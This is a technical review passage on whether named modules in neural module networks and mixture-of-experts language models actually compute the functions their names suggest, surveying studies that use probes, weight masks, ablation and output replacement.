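Designers can also give several operations to one module on purpose. D'Amario and colleagues compared three degrees of sharing: a single module for all operations, one for each group of related operations, and one for each operation. The number of steps in a program stays the same, and only the number of separate sets of weights changes. The single module computes

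`f(k, x, y) = R(W₁ * (γₖ ⊙ R(W₂ * [x; y] + b₂)) + b₁)`

where k is the operation, x and y are the inputs, and R sets negative values to zero. The convolutions W₁ and W₂ and the shifts b₁ and b₂ are the same for every operation. Only γₖ, a learned vector that scales the feature maps, depends on k. In the grouped design, each group has its own W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and γₖ distinguishes the operations within the group. In the third design, every operation has all its own weights.

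The researchers made the same choice for the image encoder, which extracts features from the picture before the modules run, and for the classifier, which turns the last output into an answer. They tested the designs on yes-or-no questions about handwritten digits that varied in digit, colour, size and brightness. They trained on only some of the 450 combinations of these attributes and tested on others.

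Every design scored close to 100% on familiar combinations, but some were about 15 points apart on new ones. Full sharing did worst, and the best designs had a separate image encoder for each group of operations. Making every part of the network specific to one operation did clearly worse than grouping. Separating only the classifiers didn't help.

On questions about letter positions, a single shared module scored 84% and separate modules scored 88.5% when each picture had two objects. With five objects, the scores rose to 99.8% and 99.96%. The degree of sharing therefore affected accuracy less than the variety of the pictures did.

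The benefits of grouping were also uneven. When D'Amario and colleagues gave Vector-NMN grouped image encoders and tested it on CLEVR objects in unfamiliar colours, accuracy on questions about an object's shape rose from 40% to 52%, and on questions about its colour from 60% to 67%. But accuracy on questions about whether two objects have the same shape fell from 89% to 79%. On familiar objects, overall accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.4%.

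All these figures describe answers, so they do not show which design's modules best match their names. Sharing a module does change what a name refers to. When one module handles every operation, `left_of` and `red` are two settings of the same network. We can still ask what the network computes in the `red` setting, but no separate part computes it, and training on questions about position can change the result. In the grouped design, a single module handles both `same_color` and `different_color`, whose correct answers are always opposite. Only the vector γₖ distinguishes the two operations, so swapping their vectors would swap their functions without changing any convolution.

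Separate weights give each named module its own part of the network, but they don't ensure that the part performs the function it is named for. An image encoder used only for questions about colour could identify the colour on its own, leaving the `color` module little to do. D'Amario and colleagues did not test for this and could not have detected it from their accuracy scores.

### Trained on a single task

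"Trained alone" can mean that a module learned from only one task, that it learned its own step from correct inputs and targets, or that the rest of the network was frozen while it trained. These procedures affect the module's role very differently.

A module is least constrained when it learns from a single task. The handwritten-digit reader that negated every bit for XOR is an extreme case, and the most separated design of D'Amario and colleagues is a less artificial one. In their simplest test, each picture shows one digit and each question is about one property, such as whether the digit is red, so the program for each question has a single step. If the encoder, module and classifier all belong to that step, the design amounts to 21 independent networks, one for each property, and each learns only from its own question.

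These networks answered almost perfectly on familiar combinations but did worse than the grouped design on new ones. Having fewer training examples than a shared network does not seem to be the reason, because the grouped design was still ahead in a single run with ten times as many examples. One possible explanation is that the network for "red" relied on other properties that happened to accompany red in its training pictures. No other question used its encoder, so training on other questions could not discourage this. If so, the network had learned to recognize "red, in the combinations seen in training", a slightly narrower function than the one it was named for.

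### Trained with correct inputs and targets

Training a module on correct examples of its own step constrains its role much more. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, trained modules this way for gSCAN, a benchmark in which an agent on a grid follows commands such as "Push a circle cautiously". The perception module locates the agent and the target, the navigation module plans a route, and the interaction module sets how many times the agent pushes or pulls. The transformation module then adapts the actions to the adverb. For "cautiously", it makes the agent look left and right before each movement.

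Ruis and Lake trained these modules separately, each on correct inputs and targets generated by a set of rules, and connected them only for testing. A module trained this way cannot learn a private encoding that its neighbour undoes, because the neighbour is absent during training. Doing the neighbour's step would not help either, since the output would no longer match the module's own target. The drawback is that no module is trained on the imperfect outputs it will receive later. This did little harm on commands similar to those in training, where the modular network got 96.4% of the action sequences exactly right and a single network trained from end to end got 97.2%.

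Separate training also let the researchers improve one module without disturbing the others. They generated 150 additional adverbs and gave them only to the transformation module. Accuracy on "pull while spinning", a combination absent from training, rose from 25.9% to 76.8%, though results varied widely between runs. The undivided network reached 25.3% with the same additional data, and its accuracy fell on four of five tests unrelated to the new adverbs.

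Correct targets define a module's role only for the kinds of example in the training data. Neither network got any command right when the target object lay in a direction not seen in training. The targets can also give a module a broader role than its name suggests. In this design, the navigation module has to plan a different route for "while zigzagging", so it does some of the work one would expect of the transformation module.

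A less strict version uses teacher forcing, which gives a step the correct result of the previous step instead of the model's prediction. Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, applied it to a module network for GQA, the dataset of questions about photographs. At each step of a program, the model uses the correct previous output with probability ε and the predicted one otherwise. Because ε decreases during training, the modules gradually have to work with one another's outputs.

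Teacher forcing supplies correct inputs but not correct targets. To add targets, Aissa and colleagues used the loss

`L = αL_att + βL_bool + γL_answer`

where the three terms measure errors in the boxes that modules attend to, in yes-or-no outputs and in final answers, and α, β and γ are weights. They compared teacher forcing alone, the additional losses alone, and both together. They also tried two ways of defining the correct boxes: "hard" matching accepts only the best-fitting proposed box, while "soft" matching accepts every box that overlaps enough with the true one.

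| Training | Accuracy, hard matching | Accuracy, soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 54.8% | 53.6% |
| Losses on module outputs only | 59.8% | 56.3% |
| Both | 63.0% | 63.2% |

Teacher forcing alone did worst because correct inputs block the error signal. When a module receives the correct input instead of the previous module's output, its errors cannot correct the previous module. An error in the answer reaches a module k steps earlier only if all k links between them use predicted outputs. This happens with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, where ε is the probability that a link uses the correct input. If ε is 0.8 and k is 3, this is less than 1%. Early modules therefore learn very little until ε has fallen, and from then on they learn through ordinary end-task training, without targets to tie them to their roles.

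The comparison does not include a model trained without either kind of guidance, so the total gain is unknown. Aissa and colleagues also examined the modules' outputs for only a few pictures. In one, a module selects a skateboard that is not white, and the next module, which is meant to pick out white things, moves the attention to a white building. The paper presents this as an example of explainable reasoning. But if the second module was meant to keep only white skateboards, it should have selected nothing, because the building was not in the selection it received. Even a module with its own targets can depart from its role in unusual cases, and a later module that checks whether anything is selected could then give the wrong answer.

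### Trained against a frozen network

A module can also learn while the rest of the network stays fixed. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on clean pictures and froze its weights. They then trained a separate module for each of six corruptions, such as blur, rotation and inverted brightness, as in a photographic negative. Each module sits between two layers of the frozen network and is meant to undo its corruption.

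The researchers train only the inversion module's weights and keep the rest of the network frozen. They pass the inverted picture through the network's first layers and the module, and the clean picture through the same layers without the module. A contrastive loss makes the two results more similar to each other than to the results for other pictures. A second loss measures whether the layers after the module still classify the picture correctly.

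The module now has to do all the adapting. In joint training, it could apply some transformation T because a later layer could learn T⁻¹, but frozen layers cannot learn. They work well only with features like those of clean pictures, so the module has to supply such features. It can still vary the lengths of the feature vectors, since the contrastive loss compares only their directions. The paper illustrates the effect with a few individual neurons but gives no overall figure. Before the module is added, a neuron may respond to very different classes in clean and inverted pictures, and afterwards it responds to similar ones.

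A module trained inside a frozen network learns whatever role its neighbours require, which may not be the role in its name. For example, a `count` module might have learned to subtract the number of selected objects from the total. A new `find` trained with that `count` frozen would then have to select the objects it was not asked to find, because any other selection would make `count` give wrong answers. Mason and colleagues avoid this problem because their target comes from clean pictures instead of another module's behaviour.

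The researchers tested their modules on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions, applying the module for each corruption in the picture. On average, this did better than two undivided networks trained on all six corruptions in nearly every comparison across three datasets. However, they ran three random seeds and reported the one with "the most pedagogical results". With another seed, the modular network did substantially worse in some cases. The method also requires knowing which corruptions a picture contains.

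Mason and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds mainly to where they inserted the modules. They chose each position by accuracy on single corruptions after five epochs of training, but position may have little effect on that accuracy and still greatly affect accuracy on combinations of corruptions. Two versions of the inversion module can do equally well on inverted pictures but differ greatly on pictures that are both inverted and blurred, because each learned to undo inversion in otherwise clean pictures and nothing in its training determined how it would handle features that blur had also changed.

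## How to find out what a module does, and what the tests miss

A network's correct answers don't show what each module computes, so researchers have to test the module itself. They can inspect its output, search for the weights that an operation depends on, disable the module, or replace its output and see whether later steps respond as expected from its name. The later tests in this list can establish more, but each can miss a repurposed module in a different way.

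Take an invented example in which two models count the dogs in pictures with five boxes. In the direct model, `find[dogs]` gives every dog a 1 and everything else a 0, and `count` adds up the values. In the complement model, `find[dogs]` does the reverse, and `count` subtracts the sum from five. Both models always answer correctly. An experimenter now shows them a picture with one dog and interferes with the output of `find`:

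| What the experimenter does to the output of `find` | Direct model's answer | Complement model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Sets every value to 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Copies in the module's own output for a picture with three dogs | 3 | 3 |
| Writes in the correct selection for the picture with three dogs | 3 | 2 |

Setting the values to 0 makes both models answer incorrectly, so their accuracy drops by the same amount, although their wrong answers differ. Copying in the module's own output from another picture gives the same answer in both models. Of these three tests, only writing in the correct selection by hand makes one model answer correctly and the other incorrectly.

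### Inspecting the output

The most direct test compares a module's output with the output its name implies. The box and span scores for faithfulness do this, as did the attached `Segment` module for IEP-Ref. If the interface is readable, the test exposes the complement model at once. It also exposes a `find[car]` that also does the work of `filter[red]`, but only if the test pictures include cars of other colours, because the module would pass if every car were red.

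When the interface is a large block of numbers, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the module's output. If a probe can recover which boxes contain dogs, the output carries that information, but the module doesn't necessarily select dogs. A probe trained on the complement model can recover the same information by learning to subtract each value from 1.

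A probe can also score well by learning the module's task itself. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained networks on handwritten digits and then retrained only the final readout to name a digit. The readout did this very well even when the recurrent weights before it were random and untrained. The test became informative only after they forced the signal through a bottleneck of five neurons, which could carry the digit's identity but little else about the picture.

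Even when a module computes some information, the network may not use it to produce its answer. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained ten networks on noisy motion and colour signals to report whichever one a context signal indicated. For each signal, they found a single direction in the network's activity that predicted the signal's strength with an R² of about 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

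### Masking weights

A weight mask identifies the weights that a trained network needs for a particular operation. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze the network, choose examples that require the operation, and train a mask that keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. Each weight i has a learned number lᵢ, and a logistic function converts it into the probability of keeping that weight, which starts at 0.9. Training minimises

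`error on the chosen examples + α Σ lᵢ`

where α determines how strongly training favours removing weights. A weight survives only if the operation suffers without it. In the end, weights with a probability above 0.5 stay and the rest go. The researchers avoided masks with intermediate values because these could rescale the weights and so change the function they compute.

Researchers test a network for two properties, specialisation and reuse. A network shows specialisation if it uses different weights for very different functions, and reuse if it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function.

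To test for specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks marking the weights each operation used overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it used all of addition's weights, the usual overlap score, intersection over union, would be only 1/3.8, or about 0.26. The researchers therefore also divided the overlap by the size of the smaller set. They concluded that networks have some tendency to specialise, though perhaps not enough to keep the two operations from interfering with each other.

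They also gave each masked network the operation its mask had not been trained for. A feed-forward network, which processes its input in a single pass, tended to perform the operation its mask was trained for anyway. With the addition mask, for example, it added when told to multiply. An LSTM, a recurrent network that works over several time steps, tended to produce invalid outputs instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled. This test is better evidence about function than the overlap is, because it shows what the remaining weights compute.

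The test for reuse required networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. The networks could have used one set of hidden weights for both sums, but they had in effect learned addition twice. When the researchers removed the weights that the LSTM needed for the first sum, its accuracy fell from 100% to 2% on that sum but stayed at 100% on the second. The same procedure left the feed-forward network with 20% accuracy on the first sum and 94% on the second. To check that the method could detect reuse, the researchers edited a feed-forward network so that both sums had to run through the same hidden weights. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in those layers, as they should if the method works.

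A module network uses the same weights for `find` wherever it occurs, but `find` could still rely on different subsets of those weights for different questions. Suppose that `find[touchdown]` returns only the longest touchdown for some questions and all of them for others. Training a separate weight mask on each kind of question, using the method of Csordás and colleagues, might reveal whether different weights are responsible, although they did not apply the method to named modules.

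Masks would not distinguish the direct model from the complement model. In either model, a mask trained on counting dogs would keep the weights that `find` and `count` need, but it would not show what `find` passes to `count`. The experimenter names those weights after the examples used to train the mask.

Masking might also create the function it seems to reveal, since earlier work had found masks that make even random networks perform a task to some extent. Csordás and colleagues tested this by masking only the early or only the late layers. If masking had changed what those layers compute, they should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only a little in every case except a large feed-forward network on the double addition task, and a smaller version of that network behaved like the others.

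### Subnetworks for the steps of a task

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used masks to look for the steps within a task, and its results give more support to the idea that networks divide up their work. In one task, a model received four pictures of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the model had to choose the picture that broke this rule. The researchers then trained a mask to detect whether one shape was inside the other, regardless of contact.

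If the model has a separate subnetwork for "inside", it should do well when the odd picture breaks the "inside" condition and badly when it breaks the "contact" condition. Removing the subnetwork should reverse this pattern. Lepori and colleagues found these results for most of the steps they examined, both in image networks and in a small version of BERT that judged grammatical agreement. However, one image network seemed to handle contact in a compact subnetwork but to spread its processing of the number of shapes more widely. In three cases, including this network's result for number, the results did not differ significantly from those of randomly initialised networks.

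These findings are compatible with the failure to reuse addition, because a network can have a separable subnetwork for "inside" and still learn another one when it has to make the same judgement elsewhere.

The image test cannot distinguish a function from its negation, however. The model turns each picture into a vector and chooses the picture whose vector is least similar to the others, measuring similarity by the dot product. Since (−a) · (−b) = a · b, reversing the sign of every vector would leave the choice unchanged. A subnetwork that represented "not inside" would therefore give the same result as one that represented "inside". The method also requires researchers to specify the steps they are looking for, so it would not reveal a function that nobody had thought to test.

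### How separate the parts have to be

Structural modularity is how cleanly a network's connections divide it into groups, and functional modularity is whether those groups do different jobs. Béna and Goodman tested whether structural modularity produces functional modularity, using two groups of 100 neurons with an adjustable number of connections between them. Each group received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise, so the groups only needed to exchange whether each digit was odd.

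They measured structural modularity by

`Q = (1/M) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)`

where M is the number of connections, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron i connects to neuron j and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of that connection if one rewired the network at random without changing how many connections each neuron has. The last factor is 1 if the two neurons belong to the same group and 0 if they do not. Q is thus the share of connections that fall within groups, minus the share expected by chance. For this network it simplifies to

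`Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)`

where p is the fraction of possible connections between the groups that exist. Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other, and it approaches 0.5 as the groups become isolated.

The researchers used three measures of functional specialisation. For the first, they retrained the readout behind the five-neuron bottleneck to see which digit a group could identify. For the second, they trained a weight mask for each digit and counted how many of the surviving weights lay in each group. For the third, they measured how similar a group's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. Each measure gave a score of 1 if a group dealt only with its own digit and 0 if it treated both alike.

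All three scores rose with Q, but only at high values. The mask score did not rise substantially until Q reached about 0.4, where 11% of the possible connections between the groups remained. The bottleneck and correlation scores did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49, where fewer than about 1% remained. At a Q of 0.35, which would count as strongly modular by the usual standards, there was little or no specialisation on any measure.

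Such different measures agree, which is reassuring, but they only show which digit a group deals with, not what it does with that digit. A group that passed on nine minus its digit could score just as high as one that passed on the digit itself.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated the study with smaller groups and measured specialisation by ablation instead of with the weight mask. Specialisation was again weak, even when Q was above 0.4. It was stronger when neurons and connections were scarce, and it disappeared when the two digits tended to be the same. It also changed while the network was running, dropping as soon as densely connected groups began to communicate. A score taken at the last step may therefore misrepresent what a module did earlier.

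A specialisation score can overlook a group's role. In some of Béna and Goodman's networks, each group had its own output, and the more confident output determined the decision. Often a single group made all the decisions and identified both digits, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a form of specialisation, but their measures scored it as a lack of specialisation.

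These are toy networks, so the thresholds for Q probably don't carry over to other designs. But the results make it doubtful that a boundary alone gives a module its own role, especially if a large interface lets a lot of information through.

### Collapse and specialisation

Some modular networks have no program that selects modules, so they have to learn which module to use along with everything else. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) measured how well such networks divide their work. They generated data from a known set of rules, such as different weighted sums of two inputs, told the network which rule applied to each example, and gave it as many modules as there were rules. The network's output was a weighted average of the modules' outputs, and they treated each weight as the probability that its module was active.

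Collapse means that the network leaves some modules unused. For R equally common rules, the worst-case measure is

`1 − R · min p(m)`

where p(m) is the overall probability that module m is active. A second version averages the underuse over all modules.

Specialisation means that each rule has its own module. One measure, alignment, calculates how far the network's pattern of activation is from the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Another, adaptation, checks whether the use of modules keeps pace when some rules become more common. A third is the inverse mutual information,

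`1 − I(m; r)/log R`

where I(m; r) measures how much the active module reveals about the rule. All these measures are 0 in the ideal case. With four rules and four modules, two of them would give the following values:

| How the network uses its modules | Worst-case collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
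| One module unused, another handling two rules | 1 | 0.25 |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on between 2 and 32 rules. They compared networks trained end to end with a version in which the correct rule determined the active module, which guaranteed perfect specialisation. This version performed best in most comparisons. The networks trained end to end specialised more than random activation would, but remained far from perfect specialisation. They chart this gap but don't give a single figure for it. Both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew. Letting only the rule indicator, and not the other inputs, determine the active module helped slightly, but training still did not find the perfect solution that was available to these networks.

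These measures describe when a module is active, not what it computes. A module network with gold programs would get a perfect alignment score even if `find` returned the complement of the correct output, because `find` would still run exactly when the program calls for it.

### Disabling a module

Ablation shows whether a model depends on a module, so it is useful for detecting absorption. If we skip `filter[red]` and pass its input straight on, and the model still counts the red cars correctly in pictures with cars of many colours, some other module must be doing the filtering. But a fall in accuracy shows only that the module matters, not which operation it performs. Both `find` modules in the invented example are indispensable, even though they select opposite things.

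Finding out what a module does, and not only how important it is, requires looking at how behaviour changes. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this with reinforcement learning agents trained to move around small grids. They penalised long connections during training, which caused groups of neurons to separate, and then used an algorithm to detect the groups. They did not design or name any modules.

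They disabled modules in the trained networks by replacing all of a module's parameters with −50, and disrupted modules by reversing the sign of every parameter. In one network for a three-dimensional grid, disabling a module reduced the return (the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal) by 36% on average, while reversing the signs reduced it by 73%.

Disabling one of the modules reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, which suggests that it controls movement along that axis. This result is more informative than the 36%, which is not enough on its own to identify what the modules do. In a network for another task, whose modules were less strictly separated, disabling one module reduced vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced horizontal moves by only 42%, so the roles were less distinct.

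Reversing a module's signs gives information about direction that disabling it does not. In a network whose agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, vertical moves led to 37 successes for every failure. Disabling the module for those moves reduced this to 9 successes for every failure, and reversing its signs led to one success for every 103 failures. Disabling a module mostly stops the agent from moving along the module's axis, while reversing it sends the agent the wrong way.

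The experimenters reversed the sign after training; no module learned to do it. If a module had learned to reverse its output during training, later parts of the network could have adapted, as `count` does in the complement model, and the return might not have fallen at all. The 73% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much harm learned negation would cause.

Both interventions are imprecise. Setting all of a module's parameters to −50 does more than remove the module, because it can feed later layers values they never received in training. Reversing all the parameters does not exactly reverse the output, because reversals in successive layers can partly cancel out. Soligo and colleagues expect that more complex networks will require changing activations instead of parameters.

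Disabling one module at a time can also miss a function that two modules share. If either can do the job alone, removing just one has no effect, so both look unimportant. Béna and Goodman cite research on brain lesions showing that single-lesion experiments can mislead about causes, including when they find a double dissociation, in which damage to each of two parts impairs a different function and spares the other.

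### Modules hidden by a rotation

Ablation results also depend on what one chooses to disable. Suppose a network computes two independent quantities, a and b, but one neuron carries a + b and another carries a − b. Disabling either neuron disrupts both a and b, so the network appears to have no separate parts. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers a and b (up to a scaling factor), and one can then remove either without affecting the other.

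Saha and colleagues looked for such hidden structure by multiplying a network's activity by a matrix and dividing the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for the remainder. They trained the matrix so that each of the first two blocks contained enough information for its task. They then set one block to zero, reversed the transformation and let the network continue. They scored double dissociation as the smaller intended loss in accuracy minus the larger unintended loss, or 0 if the difference was negative.

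The researchers applied this to recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks. They compared a task that required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the tanh activation function, dividing up individual neurons gave a score of 0.00, and searching for a better division raised it only to 0.08. A rotation gave 0.37, and a more general linear map, which can also stretch and shear, gave 0.47. In networks with the softplus activation function, dividing up individual neurons already gave 0.59. Whether a network looks modular can therefore depend on the coordinates used to examine it.

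In the networks that judged motion or colour, a linear map worked, but a rotation was not enough. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about chance, and left accuracy on colour at 84%. Removing the colour block reduced accuracy on colour to 56% and left motion at 85%.

The controls are fairly convincing evidence that the search, though flexible, doesn't find modules where there are none. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. In the networks with 11 tasks, pairs of tasks that shared part of their computation never scored above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

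Saha and colleagues report similar hidden structure in image and language models, with content separated from style, and grammar from meaning. Their evidence is weaker because they did not disable any of the blocks. They checked whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence within each block shared the expected property. This shows that the blocks contain different information, but not that the model uses them separately. The separation disappeared when they shuffled the content and style labels, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the search.

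When a named module passes on 128 feature maps, failing to find its function in any single map is weak evidence that the function is absent. Even finding a suitable block would not settle what the module computes, because setting the block to zero has the same effect whether it held a quantity or that quantity's negative.

### Replacing the output

Replacing a step's output lets us test a specific prediction. If the step computes a certain value and later steps use it, substituting the value from another example should change the answer in a predictable way.

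*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used this to test how BERT handles "not". The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Adding "not" reverses the inference, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. The program for this task first determines how the two words are related, then reverses the result if the sentence contains "not".

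Before training on such negated examples, BERT got 94.4% of the ordinary examples right but only 2.2% of the negated ones, so it almost always ignored the negation. After training, it got 90.0% right on negated examples with new words. This suggests it had learned a general reversal, but the score does not show whether it had learned the two steps.

Probes could not settle this, because they recovered the relation between the words with high accuracy from 34 of the 36 places where the researchers thought the model might store it. The researchers then chose one promising place, in the third layer at the word that differed, and replaced its contents with those from another example. The model's answer should stay the same if the two examples had the same word relation and flip if they had opposite relations.

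They did this for every pair among 2,678 examples, about seven million replacements. The predictions held for all pairs within a group of 98 examples, and within other groups of 63, 47 and 37. If the replacements had affected the answers at random, one would expect fewer than 10⁻⁸ groups of more than 20. For these examples, BERT stores the relation at this place and uses it as the program predicts. But the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples and only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset, so Geiger and colleagues claim only that the model "partially embeds" the program. Larger groups may exist, since they could not search exhaustively and tested only one place in full.

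Each module in a module network has a defined output, so it is clear where to test. But exchanging outputs between examples does not reveal every repurposed module. If later modules undo an invertible change T in a module's output, they also undo it in an output copied from another example, and the network gives the same answer as it would with a correctly named module. For this reason, the invented complement model answers 3 when it receives its own output for the picture with three dogs. The exchange shows that the output carries the right information and that later steps use it, but not that the information has the form the module's name suggests.

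Replacing a module's output with a correct one written by hand does test which form the next module takes as input. When the complement model receives the true selection of three dogs, it answers 2, which shows that `count` takes the boxes without dogs as input. The same method can detect absorption. For example, a picture has three dogs, one of them black, and the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. If `filter[black]` is given a correct selection of all three dogs and the answer is 1, `filter` is picking out the black dog itself. If the answer is 3, `filter` lets everything through, and `find` has probably been removing the other dogs in normal use. This can be checked by sending the output of `find` for the same sentence straight to `count`, which should then give 1 instead of 3.

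Replacing a module's output with the correct value requires an interface where someone can specify that value. This is easy when the output is one probability per box, but 128 feature maps with no assigned meaning have no correct value, so the experimenter can only exchange outputs the model has produced.

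## Whether named experts in language models do what their names say

Many current language models contain sub-networks called experts, and it is tempting to speak of one as "the maths expert" and another as "the Java expert". In an ordinary ("dense") Transformer, every token (a word or part of a word) passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks in a layer. A router scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then outputs

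`y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)`

where x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert, which is 0 for every expert it did not choose. OLMoE, a small open model, has 16 layers of 64 experts, and each token uses eight experts per layer. Developers mostly choose this design for efficiency, because only a fraction of the model has to run for each token.

The router does roughly what the program does in a neural module network, but it learns its choices during training and chooses again in every layer. Because an expert's output is a long vector with no assigned meaning, researchers mostly have to study the expert by observing which tokens it receives and what happens when they disable it.

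Some experts get their names before training. For example, *DEMix Layers* (2021) assigned one expert to each of eight domains of text. Such an expert has an intended role, so it can be repurposed in the strict sense. Most experts have no assigned role, and researchers label them after training by their behaviour. If one of these labels doesn't fit, the researchers have mislabelled the expert, but the expert hasn't been repurposed.

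### Experts trained for brain-inspired roles

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built a model with four experts per layer, named language, logic, social and world after four networks in the human brain. They made four copies of each layer of a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B or OLMo-2-1B), including its attention mechanism, and added a router that sends each token to one copy. The experts therefore start identical, and only training can give them different roles.

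The researchers first trained only the experts, using 3,055 worked answers. GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to one of the four roles, and the sentence went to the corresponding expert. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same data. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 examples of instructions and responses, with no constraint to preserve the roles. The objective in every stage was to predict the next token, so even the first stage determined only which text each expert learned from, not what it should compute.

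The division of text stayed almost the same through the final stage. The router sent competition maths mostly to the logic expert, texts about people's feelings to the social expert, and many humanities questions to the world expert. In the first few layers, it sent nearly everything to the language expert. Some of this evidence is circular, because GPT-5 wrote test questions from the same role descriptions that GPT-4o had used to sort the training sentences. A more independent check used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated in an earlier study. The more a sentence concerned mental states, the more likely the router was to send it to the social expert, and there was a similar link between sentences about objects and places and the world expert.

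Disabling the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two maths benchmarks, while disabling the social expert slightly increased it. This is good evidence that the model depends on the logic expert for maths. The other roles were less distinct. Disabling the world expert also substantially reduced accuracy on the social tasks in BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Disabling the language expert reduced accuracy on every benchmark, usually to chance. This would happen whatever function that expert had learned, because nearly every token passes through it in the early layers.

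AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the localizer, a method from neuroscience that finds the units that respond most differently to two kinds of input. The localizer for language mostly picked out units in the language expert, and the one for demanding reasoning mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The localizer for reasoning about other minds did not find the social expert. The researchers suggest that it had too little data, with 10 pairs of examples compared with 240 for language and 100 for demanding reasoning. The logic expert matched its name best, with support from routing, ablation and the localizer, while the social and world experts matched theirs only partly.

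Whether the experts filled their intended roles at all depended on the design. In a more standard version, the experts were only feed-forward networks and shared their layer's attention. With the same training, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model developed the intended roles, but the 3-billion-parameter one did not, and neither did a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the SmolLM2 family. Two smaller SmolLM2 models developed them only partly and often used the language expert whatever the subject. The larger of these two still scored close to the dense model, with 16.1% against 15.0% on grade-school maths problems and 26.1% against 26.4% on a broad knowledge test, so the incomplete roles could not be inferred from its accuracy.

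*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) assigned roles more directly by training each expert separately on its own domain and then combining five of them. Training on domain data alone severely damaged an expert's general abilities, so the researchers mixed in general data. The resulting experts are closer to general models with extra training in one domain than to pure specialists. The combined model did almost as well with four active experts as with all five, but its results in maths and code fell substantially with fewer than four. Either the router sometimes failed to choose the right expert or several experts contributed, since the others should not have mattered if one expert contained everything needed for maths and the router always chose it.

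### Assigned roles with overlapping representations

Experts with different assigned roles can still learn much the same thing, since they usually receive the same input and training rewards them for the same answers. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects explanations, using classifiers that combine several types of data rather than language models. On the ENRICO dataset, for instance, the model classifies app screens from a screenshot and a wireframe, a schematic drawing of the layout. It has four experts: one for information found only in the screenshot, one for information only in the wireframe, one for information in both (redundancy), and one for information that emerges only from combining them (synergy).

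Extra losses train the experts for these roles. During training, the researchers replace either the screenshot or the wireframe with random noise and compare each expert's output with its output on the original inputs. The screenshot expert's output should change when the screenshot is replaced and stay similar when the wireframe is replaced. The redundancy expert's output should stay similar in both cases.

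To measure whether explanations were faithful, Kim and colleagues ranked the input features by apparent importance to the prediction, using an attribution method. Removing the most important features should lower the predicted class's score more than removing random ones (comprehensiveness). Keeping only the most important features should preserve the score better than keeping random ones (sufficiency). The researchers calculated both differences for the top 5% to 25% of features and summarised them as two gaps, with higher values being better.

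They also tried a decorrelation loss, which penalises similarity between the experts' internal representations. On ENRICO, it reduced the average similarity from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect of each type of loss. Micro-F1 and macro-F1 both measure how well the model classifies, but macro-F1 gives every class equal weight.

| Model on ENRICO | Role losses | Decorrelation | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
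|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture of experts | No | No | 52.05 | 35.07 | 16.45 | 13.50 |
| Roles only | Yes | No | 52.74 | 38.50 | 13.21 | 8.76 |
| Decorrelation only | No | Yes | 52.05 | 33.71 | 17.53 | 10.01 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 52.05 | 38.58 | 29.05 | 16.17 |

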